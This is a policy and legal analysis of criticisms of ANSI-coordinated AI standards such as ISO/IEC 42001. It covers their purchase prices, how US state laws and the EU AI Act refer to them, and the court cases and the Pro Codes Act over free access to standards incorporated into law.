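# Criticisms of ANSI-coordinated AI standards: paid access, participation fees and industry dominance

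## Who makes AI standards in the United States, and when do they matter in law?

A technical standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions for a product, a service or a way of working. Standards specify the pitch of screw threads, the wiring of houses and, more recently, how companies should manage their AI systems. Most standards are voluntary and have legal force only if a legislature or an agency grants it, but companies follow them because customers, insurers or regulators expect it.

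In the United States, private organisations write most standards, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, coordinates their work. ANSI accredits these organisations, known as standards developers. Its members include businesses, professional societies, standards developers, government agencies, and consumer and labour organisations, according to its press release *Using AI Responsibly* (2023). ANSI also represents the country abroad, including as the US member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and, through a national committee, of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Those two private bodies jointly publish most formal international standards on AI. Criticism of the system concerns who can read the standards and who gets to write them. The strength of the complaint about reading depends heavily on how the law uses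 the standards.

### From proposal to published text

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, is a useful example because lawmakers have referred to it. It mainly covers the management of AI rather than its engineering. A company that adopts it sets up an "AI management system" of policies, responsibilities and regular checks for the AI it develops, sells or uses. The contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) indicates what this involves. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign roles. Staff assess the risks, decide how to treat them, and assess the impact of the AI systems. Internal auditors and managers then review the results and correct any problems. An annex adds reference controls. Because the core of the document consists of requirements rather than just advice, an outside auditor can certify a company against it.

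The drafting took place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. SC 42 dates from 2017, and its members are countries, not companies. ANSI counted 63 members at the end of 2023, more than a third of them developing nations. A new standard normally starts when a national member proposes it and enough other members agree to take part. Experts in a working group write a draft, the member countries comment on it, and the group revises it. The decisive ballot is on the draft international standard, and each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against.

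Some organisations take part as liaisons, which can argue for changes to a draft but cannot vote on it. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the OECD among SC 42's liaisons, and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as a liaison that participates only at working-group level.

A national committee called a Technical Advisory Group (TAG) decides the US voting position on each draft, and ANSI transmits it to ISO and IEC. For SC 42, the TAG is the AI committee of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), according to INCITS's *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups*. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association that represents technology companies, runs INCITS. The contact list in ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology* gives an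 ITI address for an INCITS director.

ANSI also holds the secretariat of SC 42 and of its parent committee, JTC 1, so its staff organise meetings, circulate drafts and administer ballots. ISO and IEC rules require a secretariat to act neutrally and set aside its national position, and the role carries no extra vote. The role still has some standing, and ANSI presents it that way. In its release on ISO/IEC 42001, ANSI announced that the United States had led development of the standard. ANSI, a private institution, therefore administers the international committee, submits the US vote to it and sells the finished text.

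### What the texts cost

In June 2026, ISO charged 225 Swiss francs (CHF) for the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023). In March, IEC charged CHF 155 for ISO/IEC 23894, 26 pages of guidance on managing AI risk (IEC, 2023). A third SC 42 text, ISO/IEC 42005, covers the assessment of an AI system's effects on people and society. ISO sells it with ISO/IEC 42001 for CHF 365 in its *Responsible AI governance and impact standards package*. The two have a combined list price of CHF 406, so ISO/IEC 42005 alone costs about CHF 181. All three would cost roughly CHF 560 before discounts. A sizeable AI company would not notice that sum, but it might matter to a tenants' association trying to find out what checks a landlord's screening software should have undergone.

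ANSI's own shop sells both the international edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and the national version from INCITS (2024), an identical adoption under an American number. Prices for the same text vary by seller. The Irish shop Standards.ie lists ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) at €285.94 before tax.

At least one SC 42 standard is free. ISO (2022) offers ISO/IEC 22989, the 60-page standard on AI concepts and terminology, for CHF 0, and AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 22989* (2022), an entry in a British catalogue of AI standards, also describes it as free to access. But readers have to know where to find the free copy, because the standard is also sold. Estonia's national standards body lists the same text from ISO/IEC (2022) at €272.12 including tax, and the paid bundles in ANSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* include it twice.

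Free release is an exception that a committee must request. A joint ISO and IEC review of ISO/IEC JTC 1's free standards recommended revisiting the approval criteria to make them clear and easy to apply. It also found that the organisations collected too little data to judge the value of free access. The public can currently read SC 42's definitions for free but must pay for the requirements and most of the guidance that use them.

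### Three ways a law can use a standard

Whether that matters to anyone other than the buyer depends on the standard's legal role. A law can require people to follow a standard, reward those who do, or cite it as guidance. These roles are easy to confuse because the statute or regulation names the standard in each case.

A standard becomes legally binding through incorporation by reference. The lawmaker names a document, usually in a particular edition, and it binds people as if the law had reprinted it. American regulators do this often. The rules for nuclear power plants, for instance, incorporate parts of the boiler and pressure vessel code that the engineering society ASME writes and sells. Federal agencies can incorporate a standard if the text is reasonably available to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register approves. In a 1996 statute, Congress also told agencies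 to use privately developed consensus standards where practical. The case for free access is strongest for incorporated standards, because a person who cannot afford the document cannot read part of the law. Courts have ruled on whether the law therefore requires free access, mostly in disputes over building and safety codes.

Some laws leave a standard optional but give those who follow it a legal benefit, such as a defence in an enforcement case or a presumption that they have met the law's requirements. Others may comply with the law in a different way, but they have to make their own case that they have done so. Buying the standard is then more like paying for the easiest way to comply with the law than paying to read it.

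Guidance is weaker still. A statute may tell companies to consider a standard, or mention it as one acceptable model, without giving them any particular advantage for following it. A private contract also gives a standard limited legal force, because the obligation comes from the contract and binds only the parties to it. For example, a hospital buying diagnostic software can require its supplier to hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, and the supplier must then comply or lose the sale.

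### Colorado's rise and retreat

The Colorado General Assembly's AI act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), shows how these roles can overlap. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Companies that deployed these systems had to run a risk-management programme to guard against discrimination. The act referred to ISO/IEC 42001 in two places.

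The act first used the standard as one way to judge a deployer's compulsory programme, which had to be reasonable given the company's size, the nature of its systems, the data involved and a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The company could use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes for free. It could instead use ISO/IEC 42001, another recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the act's own requirements, or one designated by the state's attorney general. Companies therefore did not have to use the paid standard.

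The act's other reference gave companies a defence against enforcement. A company could use it if it had discovered and cured the violation, for example through an internal review, and otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Naming both supports the criticism of paid access, because the clearest way to qualify for the defence included a document that companies had to buy. However, the act again accepted an equivalent framework or one chosen by the attorney general. The company had the burden of proof, so relying on a framework the act did not name would have taken more argument, but no company had to buy the ISO text to comply with the law.

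Colorado has since replaced the act with a law that contains neither reference. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against its enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to a law firm's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The 2024 provisions formally remain in law until the replacement takes effect.

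The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), relies on consumer notices, record-keeping, correction of wrong data and human review of adverse decisions. It names no ISO, NIST or other technical standard. According to *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the bill also drops the duty to maintain a risk programme and the affirmative defences, the two provisions that had given ISO/IEC 42001 a place in the original act.

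### Other American laws

Other states' laws refer to standards in similarly loose terms. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires those who deploy AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk policy that considers NIST's framework, ISO's AI management standard or another recognised framework. Texas's 2025 AI act offers a defence to a company that finds a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could presumably qualify as such a framework, though the Texas act does not name it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but does not specify which ones.

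None of these statutes makes a paid AI standard binding. Other American laws might, since fifty states and dozens of federal agencies can cite standards, and a rule on medical devices or vehicles may cover AI by citing a technical document that no AI statute mentions. The prominent state AI laws treat SC 42's work as one option among several, generally alongside a free federal alternative. The criticism of paid access is therefore weaker for AI than for building codes, where the paid text is often legally binding. It could quickly become stronger, since a regulation can incorporate a standard in a single line.

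### The European presumption

Paid AI standards stand to gain more legal weight in the European Union. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems can rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but the presumption is valuable because a company without it has to demonstrate compliance by its own means. American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe face the same choice.

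The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 almost certainly does not carry the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The edition's foreword does not mention a Commission request, and its contents list shows no annex matching clauses of the standard to articles of the AI Act, which a harmonised standard would ordinarily have. CEN's adoption obliges national standards bodies to make the document a national standard, but does not by itself tie it to any EU law. For example, EVS (2024), the Estonian standards body, enters "None" under directives or regulations for the European edition of the risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894.

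### The three criticisms

Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, objects to any charge for reading standards that laws refer to. That objection applies to AI wherever a law relies on SC 42's paid texts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has argued that the time and money needed for committee work keep public-interest groups out of AI standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, argues that large technology companies dominate the European committee writing standards for the AI Act. Critics can make a similar criticism of INCITS, a US committee run by a technology trade association.

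## Must a standard that a law refers to be free to read?

The case for free access rests on the old rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. If the state can punish someone for breaking a rule, that person should be able to read it without paying a private publisher. The US Supreme Court restated this principle in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), when it held that Georgia could not claim copyright in the annotations to its official code, which an arm of the state legislature had produced.

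Technical standards are a harder case because private organisations, not legislators, write them and own the copyright before any law refers to them. Publishers argue that a government cannot cancel that copyright by citing their document in a regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations alone incorporates private standards more than 27,000 times.

In two recent appeals, courts considered whether posting an incorporated standard online is fair use, without choosing directly between these positions. Fair use is a defence to a claim of copyright infringement. Judges weigh four factors listed in the Copyright Act: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The publisher can keep its copyright even if the copier wins on fair use.

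### Ten years of litigation over Public.Resource.Org

Three standards developers sued the non-profit Public.Resource.Org in 2013: the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) and ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating and air conditioning. According to the D.C. Circuit's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2023), the last appeal ruling in the case, the non-profit had posted hundreds of standards incorporated into law, which anyone could view, download or print.

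In 2017 the federal district court in Washington ruled for the publishers, who had asked for judgment on a sample of nine standards. It rejected the fair-use defence and ordered Public.Resource.Org to take the nine down. The appeal court reversed that decision in 2018. It faulted both sides for treating the standards as if they were all alike, and told the district court to find out what each one contained, how the law incorporated it and how much of it Public.Resource.Org had copied.

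The parties then assembled evidence on 217 standards, 191 of them from ASTM. The district court analysed each one in a 187-page appendix and ruled in March 2022 that posting 184 was fair use. Regulations had incorporated 153 of those, and the other 31 had the same text as incorporated standards, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc* (2022), an official summary. Posting another 32 was not fair use, because nobody had shown that a law incorporated them and they differed in substance from the versions that laws incorporated. A regulation had incorporated only parts of the remaining standard, and the court ruled that posting only those parts was fair use.

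The publishers appealed, and ANSI and six standards organisations filed a joint brief supporting them. Public.Resource.Org did not contest its loss on the 32 standards and removed them from its site. In September 2023 the D.C. Circuit upheld the district court's decision in full, including its refusal to issue an injunction over texts the non-profit had already taken down.

### How the court weighed the four factors

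Public.Resource.Org charged nothing for the standards, which helped it on the first factor, the purpose of the copying. The court also found that the non-profit and the publishers had different purposes. ASTM and the others write standards to recommend good engineering practice, while Public.Resource.Org posts them to tell people what the law is. An exact copy can serve a new purpose, and the judges compared the non-profit to a reporter who quotes a speech word for word to tell the audience what the speaker said, without asking them to believe it.

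The publishers objected that people could already read the standards for free in online reading rooms. The court was not persuaded, because all but one of the rooms had opened after Public.Resource.Org began posting the standards. Readers also could not search, print or download the text in these rooms, and it blurred when they enlarged it.

The court considered the nature of the work as one factor in fair use. Copyright protects facts less strongly than fiction, and standards are mostly factual. The legal force of incorporated standards weakened the publishers' position further. The court gave this factor heavy weight in favour of fair use where incorporating a standard has practically the same effect as copying it into the regulation.

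The publishers fought hardest over how much the non-profit had copied. They accepted that some passages are essential to understanding a legal duty, such as NFPA's requirement to inspect portable fire extinguishers every month, which a federal regulation imposes on shipyards. But they argued that the non-profit had no similar reason to post test methods or background. A fuel regulation, for example, caps the lead in certain gasoline at 0.05 grams per gallon, as measured by an ASTM procedure. Another regulation applies NFPA's life-safety code to veterans' cemeteries, although the code also covers houses and schools. The D.C. Circuit declined to divide the texts this way. It reasoned that everything an agency has validly incorporated has the force of law, and that even background passages can help a reader interpret a duty. The judges added, however, that the distinction might matter in a case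 against a company that sold copies.

The effect on the market was the closest question. The district court had counted this factor in favour of fair use, but the appeal court called it equivocal and decided the case on the other three. It acknowledged that the argument that few people will buy a document they can download for free was appealing. But the publishers had replaced all 185 standards at issue in the appeal with newer editions, which builders and engineers might still buy. The evidence of lost sales was also thin. ASTM's sales had grown during the fifteen years that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards. NFPA's had fallen recently, but they rise and fall with its publication cycle, and ASHRAE offered no evidence of harm. The publishers relied mainly on an expert report that described possible losses without seriously trying to measure them.

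### What the ruling leaves to the publishers

The decision protects people who post incorporated text without commercial purpose, but not those who post a newer edition that no law has adopted, which is often the edition the industry uses. It also does not create a right to free standards. ASTM, NFPA and ASHRAE keep their copyrights and may still sell the documents, including the incorporated ones.

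Publishers also do not have to make their standards free, so the public can read an incorporated standard without paying only if its publisher chooses to offer it or a volunteer takes on the work and legal risk of posting it. Public.Resource.Org bought paper copies, scanned them and then spent a decade in court. The ruling binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., though judges elsewhere can follow its reasoning.

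### A company makes the same argument

Judges in another circuit soon had to decide whether a business could rely on that reasoning. In April 2024 UpCodes, a for-profit start-up that runs a searchable database of building codes, began posting ten ASTM standards on construction steel and aluminium, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026). The law incorporated these standards indirectly. Philadelphia and other places had adopted the International Building Code, a private model code whose 2018 edition incorporated the ten standards.

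The district court refused ASTM's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have ordered UpCodes to take the standards down while the lawsuit continued. On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeal court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, upheld the refusal because it found that UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair-use defence. The court was predicting the outcome from an early record, and the final decision could differ.

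The judges gave little weight to UpCodes' commercial status. Anyone with a free account can read the standards on the site, and subscribers pay for extras such as bookmarks, annotations and AI tools. The judges therefore thought that customers were paying for the tools and not for ASTM's text, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). They also accepted the copying of entire standards, including "non-mandatory" passages, because the building code had incorporated the whole documents.

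The market factor again did not clearly favor either side. UpCodes's copies could clearly replace ASTM's, but ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards, and the court did not know whether free old editions reduced sales of new ones. It also had no figures for the share of ASTM's revenue that came from incorporated standards. The judges acknowledged that the public would suffer if the losses were large enough to stop ASTM from writing and updating safety standards. Better revenue data, which ASTM holds, could therefore change the result.

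The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with what the company did, which was to copy documents word for word and offer them to people who would otherwise use ASTM's versions. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court had told judges to ask how far a copy's purpose differs from the original's, and to weigh that difference against commercial use. The Alliance also points to *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, in which another appeals court rejected a non-profit's argument that free copies of whole books served public access to knowledge. The Alliance says UpCodes uses free standards to attract visitors whom it can turn into subscribers.

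Some of this is persuasive. The Third Circuit itself accepted that ASTM and UpCodes both serve architects, engineers and builders who want to comply with the rules. A builder working under the 2018 code needs the standards it names, so an old edition may keep its value as long as the law refers to it. The Alliance's warning that the same logic would excuse the piracy of novels and films is weaker, because both appeal courts relied on the legal force of the copied text, which novels and films lack.

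The lawsuit now returns to the district court for a fuller record. In a dispute about AI training, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit ordered both sides on 27 April to explain what effect, if any, the UpCodes ruling had on their appeal. Ross had used editorial summaries from Thomson Reuters's legal database to develop an AI product, and argues that its copying, too, was transformative.

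### Could a non-profit post ISO/IEC 42001?

These cases involved standards that regulators had made part of binding rules. The American AI laws described earlier mostly make following a standard optional, so the rulings may not apply to them in the same way. Suppose a state gives companies a legal defence if they comply with ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, much as Colorado's 2024 act did, and a non-profit buys the standard and posts the whole text for anyone to download.

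The non-profit would have a reasonable argument about the purpose of its use, because it charges nothing and wants to show people what a company must do to qualify for the defence. That information matters to companies and to a rejected job applicant who doubts that an employer has met the standard. But the non-profit could not simply say "this is the law", as Public.Resource.Org did, because such a statute does not require anyone to follow ISO/IEC 42001.

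The non-profit's argument about the nature of the work has the same weakness. ISO/IEC 42001 is a technical document, which helps the non-profit, but the strongest point in the ASTM cases was that incorporation turned the standards into law. ISO could argue that the statute merely mentions its document as one acceptable model. If a court agreed, the standard would look more like the 32 on which Public.Resource.Org lost. It would be much closer to the 184 on which the non-profit won if the court decided that the legislature had written the standard's requirements into the defence.

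Whether it could post the whole text would depend on the statute's wording. A company that must comply with the entire standard needs to read all of it, but a summary might be enough if the statute only requires companies to consider the standard. In 2022, the district court made a similar point about standards that the law had not incorporated, saying that a paraphrase could have informed the public.

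The largest difference is in the market. Public.Resource.Org and UpCodes mainly posted old editions while publishers sold newer ones. Here the non-profit would be giving away the current edition, which companies need for certification, and sales of the INCITS version could fall too. ISO and ANSI would still need evidence of lost sales, since both appeal courts wanted figures and not just a plausible argument, but they would probably find it easier to produce than ASTM did.

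A court could reasonably rule either way. The non-profit would have a stronger case if a regulation required, say, hospitals to follow ISO/IEC 42001, because the text would then be binding and the first three factors would closely resemble those in the ASTM cases. Even then, the sale of a current edition would make the market factor harder to dismiss. If the legislature later removed the reference, as Colorado has done, the non-profit would lose most of its justification for keeping the text online.

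### Europe puts the duty on public institutions

American courts ask whether a private person may copy a standard. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, decided on 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union instead considered whether the European Commission had to release one. Public.Resource.Org and the Irish non-profit Right to Know had requested four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission had rejected the request in order to protect the publishers' commercial interests.

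EU rules on access to documents allow such a refusal unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The court found that the rule of law created such an interest, because harmonised standards form part of EU law through their legal effects and people must therefore be able to read them. It annulled the refusal without deciding whether the standards were protected by copyright. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2026) stress that this protection has not changed.

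The Commission interpreted the judgment broadly. According to the National Board of Trade Sweden's *Uncertainty in standardisation*, it concluded that the public must have free access to all harmonised standards, including those based on international texts. *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’* (2026), a summary by the machine-safety software company IBF Solutions, reports that national standards bodies set up platforms to provide access. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 13 November 2024* (2025), the two non-profits sued the Commission again in November 2024 because it had not supplied documents in the format they requested and had not explained why.

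On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release some of ISO and IEC's international standards to people who had asked for them. In December the two organisations asked the EU's General Court to annul that decision. According to *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, they argue that the March judgment covered only harmonised standards and that the Commission neither consulted them nor weighed the public interest in releasing international ones. They also argue that the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation and breached the EU's obligations under world trade agreements.

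It is unclear whether the General Court has ruled on either action. The dispute affected the supply of harmonised standards. IBF Solutions reports that new European editions of ISO and IEC standards were temporarily not put forward for citation in the Official Journal, but that citations had resumed by September 2026.

A later judgment partly weakens and partly strengthens ISO and IEC's case. It arose because a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the authorities to act against filter cigarettes. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and prescribes ISO methods for measuring them. The foundation wanted a different method, partly because the ISO one takes too little account of smokers covering part of the filter. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), a press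 release on the judgment of 21 April, explains that people must have free access to the ISO standards in the directive. The foundation had been able to read them, so it could not insist on another method.

The judgment makes it harder to argue that the public interest in access is limited to harmonised standards. But the court also held that the EU must bear the cost of free access where its laws impose obligations through international standards, particularly if those standards are copyrighted. That gives some support to ISO and IEC's demand for compensation.

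For AI, the European rulings matter most once the Commission cites a harmonised standard under the AI Act, because the public would then have a strong claim to read it for free, even if the text came from ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 42001 is probably not such a standard, and the AI Act does not prescribe it as the tobacco directive prescribes ISO's test methods. If a standard does qualify, people outside Europe may also benefit. ISO and IEC complain that the Commission releases texts to anyone in the world who asks, so an American tenants' association might be able to get a document from the Commission that it would have to buy at home.

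## Why do standards bodies charge, and could they do without?

Writing a standard costs money even when the experts who draft it are unpaid. If readers stop buying the text, someone else has to cover that cost, or the publisher will revise the standard less often. ANSI makes this financial argument alongside a legal one about copyright, which recent court rulings have weakened. Hardly anyone has tested the financial argument with figures.

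### ANSI's case

In a February 2011 white paper, ANSI argued that a standard is a work of authorship, so copyright law gives its owner control over copies even after a government cites the standard.

*Statement of Jim Pauley* (2026), the testimony of NFPA's president to a House subcommittee, describes the costs of a large standards developer. NFPA maintains more than 300 codes and standards through over 250 technical committees. Volunteers serve on the committees, but NFPA pays for technical staff, editors, computer systems and hundreds of multi-day meetings a year. Each standard takes two years or more to write and comes up for revision every three to five years, so these costs are ongoing.

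The White House budget office tells agencies to use private standards where practicable and to "observe and protect" the copyright holder's rights. ANSI concludes that the government needs to leave private authors a reason to keep writing standards. It also thinks a publisher can make incorporated text "reasonably available", as federal law requires, for example by offering read-only viewing or charging a reasonable price. The Office of the Federal Register similarly concluded in 2013 that federal law did not require free online access to every incorporated standard.

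ANSI also told Congress, in its *Written Testimony of the American National Standards Institute* (2014), that standards developers fund their operations at least partly through sales and licensing. It argued that this income lets them keep participation fees low and stay independent of anyone who might pay to influence a standard.

Selling standards makes low participation fees possible but doesn't guarantee them. NFPA charges committee members nothing and, according to Pauley, takes no money from the industries its standards affect. INCITS sells its edition of ISO/IEC 42001 but still charges organisations to join its AI committee.

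The claim about independence is also only partly right. NFPA's customers include builders and manufacturers that have to follow its codes, although buying a finished code gives them less influence than sponsoring a draft would. A publisher that depends on sales has an incentive to seek laws that make its text compulsory, because they bring in customers.

The white paper predates the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling and the Third Circuit's 2026 ruling, so its list of cases is no longer a reliable guide. ANSI has since changed its tone. In February 2025, ANSI (2025) told developers that case law "is trending" towards limiting copyright in incorporated standards. By May 2026, ANSI (2026) said the case law had "moved decisively" in that direction and urged developers to reconsider their business models. ANSI still maintains that copyright survives incorporation, and neither appeals court denied this.

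### What the accounts can show

ANSI took in $96.3 million in 2024 and spent almost the same amount, according to ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes non-profits' tax data. In its tax filing, ANSI attributed $50.8 million of that revenue and $35.2 million of its expenses to "standards facilitation". The surplus of about $15.6 million therefore helped to pay for ANSI's other activities.

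The $50.8 million covers ANSI's work as the US member of ISO and IEC as well as sales of standards, and the entry does not separate sales from membership dues. ANSI's accounts also cannot show what it costs to write a standard, because other organisations do the writing.

ProPublica's figures for what appears to be ASTM, a standards developer, show revenue of $134.7 million and expenses of $127.8 million in 2024. About 80% of the revenue came from "program services", the tax category for an organisation's main activities, which can include training and testing as well as publications. Net assets were $466.1 million, equal to more than three and a half years of spending. An organisation with those reserves could survive a few years of falling sales, though some of the assets may be hard to spend, and reserves would not replace a permanent loss of income.

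The share of sales that comes from standards incorporated into law would be the most useful figure for judging whether free access would ruin a developer or barely affect it. The Third Circuit did not have that figure for ASTM, and neither NFPA nor ASME gave one when they testified to Congress two weeks after the ruling. Total revenue alone is not enough, because a publisher might depend on a few incorporated codes or earn most of its money from new editions that no law has adopted yet.

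Mass Law Blog, a legal commentary site, argues that the D.C. Circuit underestimated the economic consequences for standards developers. That may be right, but developers have made this argument for more than a decade without publishing the sales breakdown that would support it.

### Reading without buying

Many developers let people read incorporated standards on screen for free. ANSI runs a shared portal for this, which opened with 13 developers signed up and now lists 28, including ISO, IEC, NFPA and the engineering institute IEEE. Some of them host the texts on their own websites. ASTM and ASME are not listed, although ASTM has its own reading room.

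The portal is free but inconvenient. According to ANSI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a reader must first install a plug-in, then fill in a form and accept a licence agreement. The form on ANSI's *Registration* page requires a name, email address, postal address, telephone number and organisation, and readers must complete it again if they return another day. The file opens only on the device that downloaded it and stops working after 30 days. Readers cannot print it, save it or copy text from it. ANSI's *Access to ISO or IEC is Restricted to North American users only* directs readers elsewhere to their own national standards bodies.

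These limits matter little to a homeowner checking one clause, but they seriously hinder a journalist comparing two editions or a tenants' association that wants to quote a requirement in a complaint. Locked files also may not work with the software that reads text aloud to blind users. Public.Resource.Org raised this problem in its litigation with ASTM and intended its own copies partly to solve it.

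The portal also holds only what federal regulations have incorporated. It offers the edition named in the regulation, which may be out of date, and leaves out standards that only a state or city has adopted. No SC 42 standard, including ISO/IEC 42001, appears among the joint ISO and IEC texts in ANSI's *ISO IBR Standards*. The list does include a 2025 standard on age assurance, a field that covers software that estimates a person's age from a photograph, and an older standard on the format of face images. A federal rule can therefore reach AI products through a standard without "artificial intelligence" in its title.

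### The Pro Codes Act

Congress is considering the Pro Codes Act, which would make free viewing a condition of copyright. Representatives Darrell Issa, a Republican, and Deborah Ross, a Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 4072, in June 2025. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version, S. 4145, in March 2026.

Under the bill, a standard would keep its copyright after a government incorporated it, provided that the developer put the incorporated text online for free within a reasonable time of learning of the incorporation. PolicyRisk's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by a bill-tracking service, says the Senate version would require a searchable format. Under the House version, according to PolicyRisk's *HR4072*, the text would need a searchable table of contents or index and would have to meet federal accessibility rules for people with disabilities. A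 developer could require readers to open an account only if the account was free and the developer did not use their personal data without express consent. Anyone who claimed that a developer had broken these conditions would have to prove it.

Readers would get something better than ANSI's present portal, but not a right to print, copy or republish the text. A law that merely confirmed the copyright might not overturn either appeal ruling, because both rested on fair use. It could still help publishers, because a court might see less need for a volunteer's copy if the publisher's own version were searchable and accessible.

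### Why the developers disagree

NFPA supports the bill, which would require it to change relatively little because it already lets people read its incorporated standards online for free. It earns its money from electricians, builders and others who use the codes at work and want a proper copy. Pauley says they pay less than $170 for one, even for the 900-page National Electrical Code, or subscribe to the whole catalogue. NFPA sees the threat as coming from companies such as UpCodes that build a business on republishing the text.

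Pauley calls the public access problem a "manufactured crisis" and says NFPA has never seen genuine evidence of someone suffering because they could not read an incorporated standard. The absence of such cases is some evidence for his view. But judging by when publishers opened their reading rooms, the free access he cites may exist partly because of the people he criticises.

ASME takes almost the opposite position. Its general counsel told the same hearing that the bill "picks winners and losers" among standards developers (*Written Testimony of John Delli Venneri*, 2026). While NFPA's codes often become state or city law, ASME writes technical documents mainly for industry, on subjects such as air filtration in nuclear plants and the integrity of gas pipelines, and regulators then refer to them. Such specialised standards probably have few buyers, some of whom might read a free copy on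 screen instead of buying one.

Delli Venneri objects mainly to ASME's lack of control. It cannot stop a government from incorporating a standard, so a single local official could force it to choose between publishing that standard for free and losing the copyright. The bill offers no compensation, which he argues may violate the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property without payment. ISO and IEC are making a similar argument against the European Commission. He also warns that weaker copyright would cost the United States influence over international standards while China is trying to gain it. This last point depends on a large fall in income, which he does not estimate.

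The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, traces the split to two business models. Some developers write standards for companies to adopt voluntarily, while others seek adoption into law. ICLE's *The Curious Overlap of Standards Settings and Copyright Protection* (2025) warns that the bill would treat both alike and in effect create a compulsory licence, requiring owners to let others use their work on terms set by Congress. This objection has some force. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that some incorporated standards serve only as references or guidance and impose no legal duty. The case for making developers give those away is weaker than the case for free access to a compulsory building code.

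SC 42's standards look more like ASME's than NFPA's, because their drafters write for companies, not legislatures. If a city incorporated ISO/IEC 42001 into a rule for its software suppliers, ISO and IEC could face the choice ASME describes.

Public-access groups object to the bill for a different reason. In the UpCodes case, the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) joined a brief arguing that no private party can own the law or limit access to it, according to ARL's *Court Rules in Favor of Public Access to Information*. Public.Resource.Org and the repair website iFixit also joined. By that principle, the bill does not go far enough, because the publisher would still decide who may copy a legal text and how they may use it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that wrote the brief, has campaigned against the bill.

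ANSI accredits developers on both sides of the debate over the Pro Codes Act, and it did not mention the bill when it announced its updated advice in May 2026. The bill has moved slowly. The House subcommittee held its hearing on 21 April, and PolicyRisk lists no recorded vote on the House version. The Senate version was still with the Judiciary Committee at the start of September, according to PolicySoup's *Pro Codes Act of 2026* (2026).

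### Citing a standard without incorporating it

Agencies could also avoid the dispute by changing how they refer to standards. ANSI's *Use of Standards in Regulation* gives examples. The Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of standards it recognises for medical devices. The Environmental Protection Agency lets makers of plumbing parts either self-certify that a product meets the agency's lead limits or follow a voluntary standard with the same requirements. Other rules describe the kind of standard a company must use and let the company choose which one.

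ANSI presents these options as a way for agencies to keep using private standards if developers can no longer afford incorporation. They could make things worse for readers. A company may feel as much pressure to follow a standard on an agency's list as an incorporated one, but it is harder to argue that the listed standard's text has become law, and the Pro Codes Act might not cover it.

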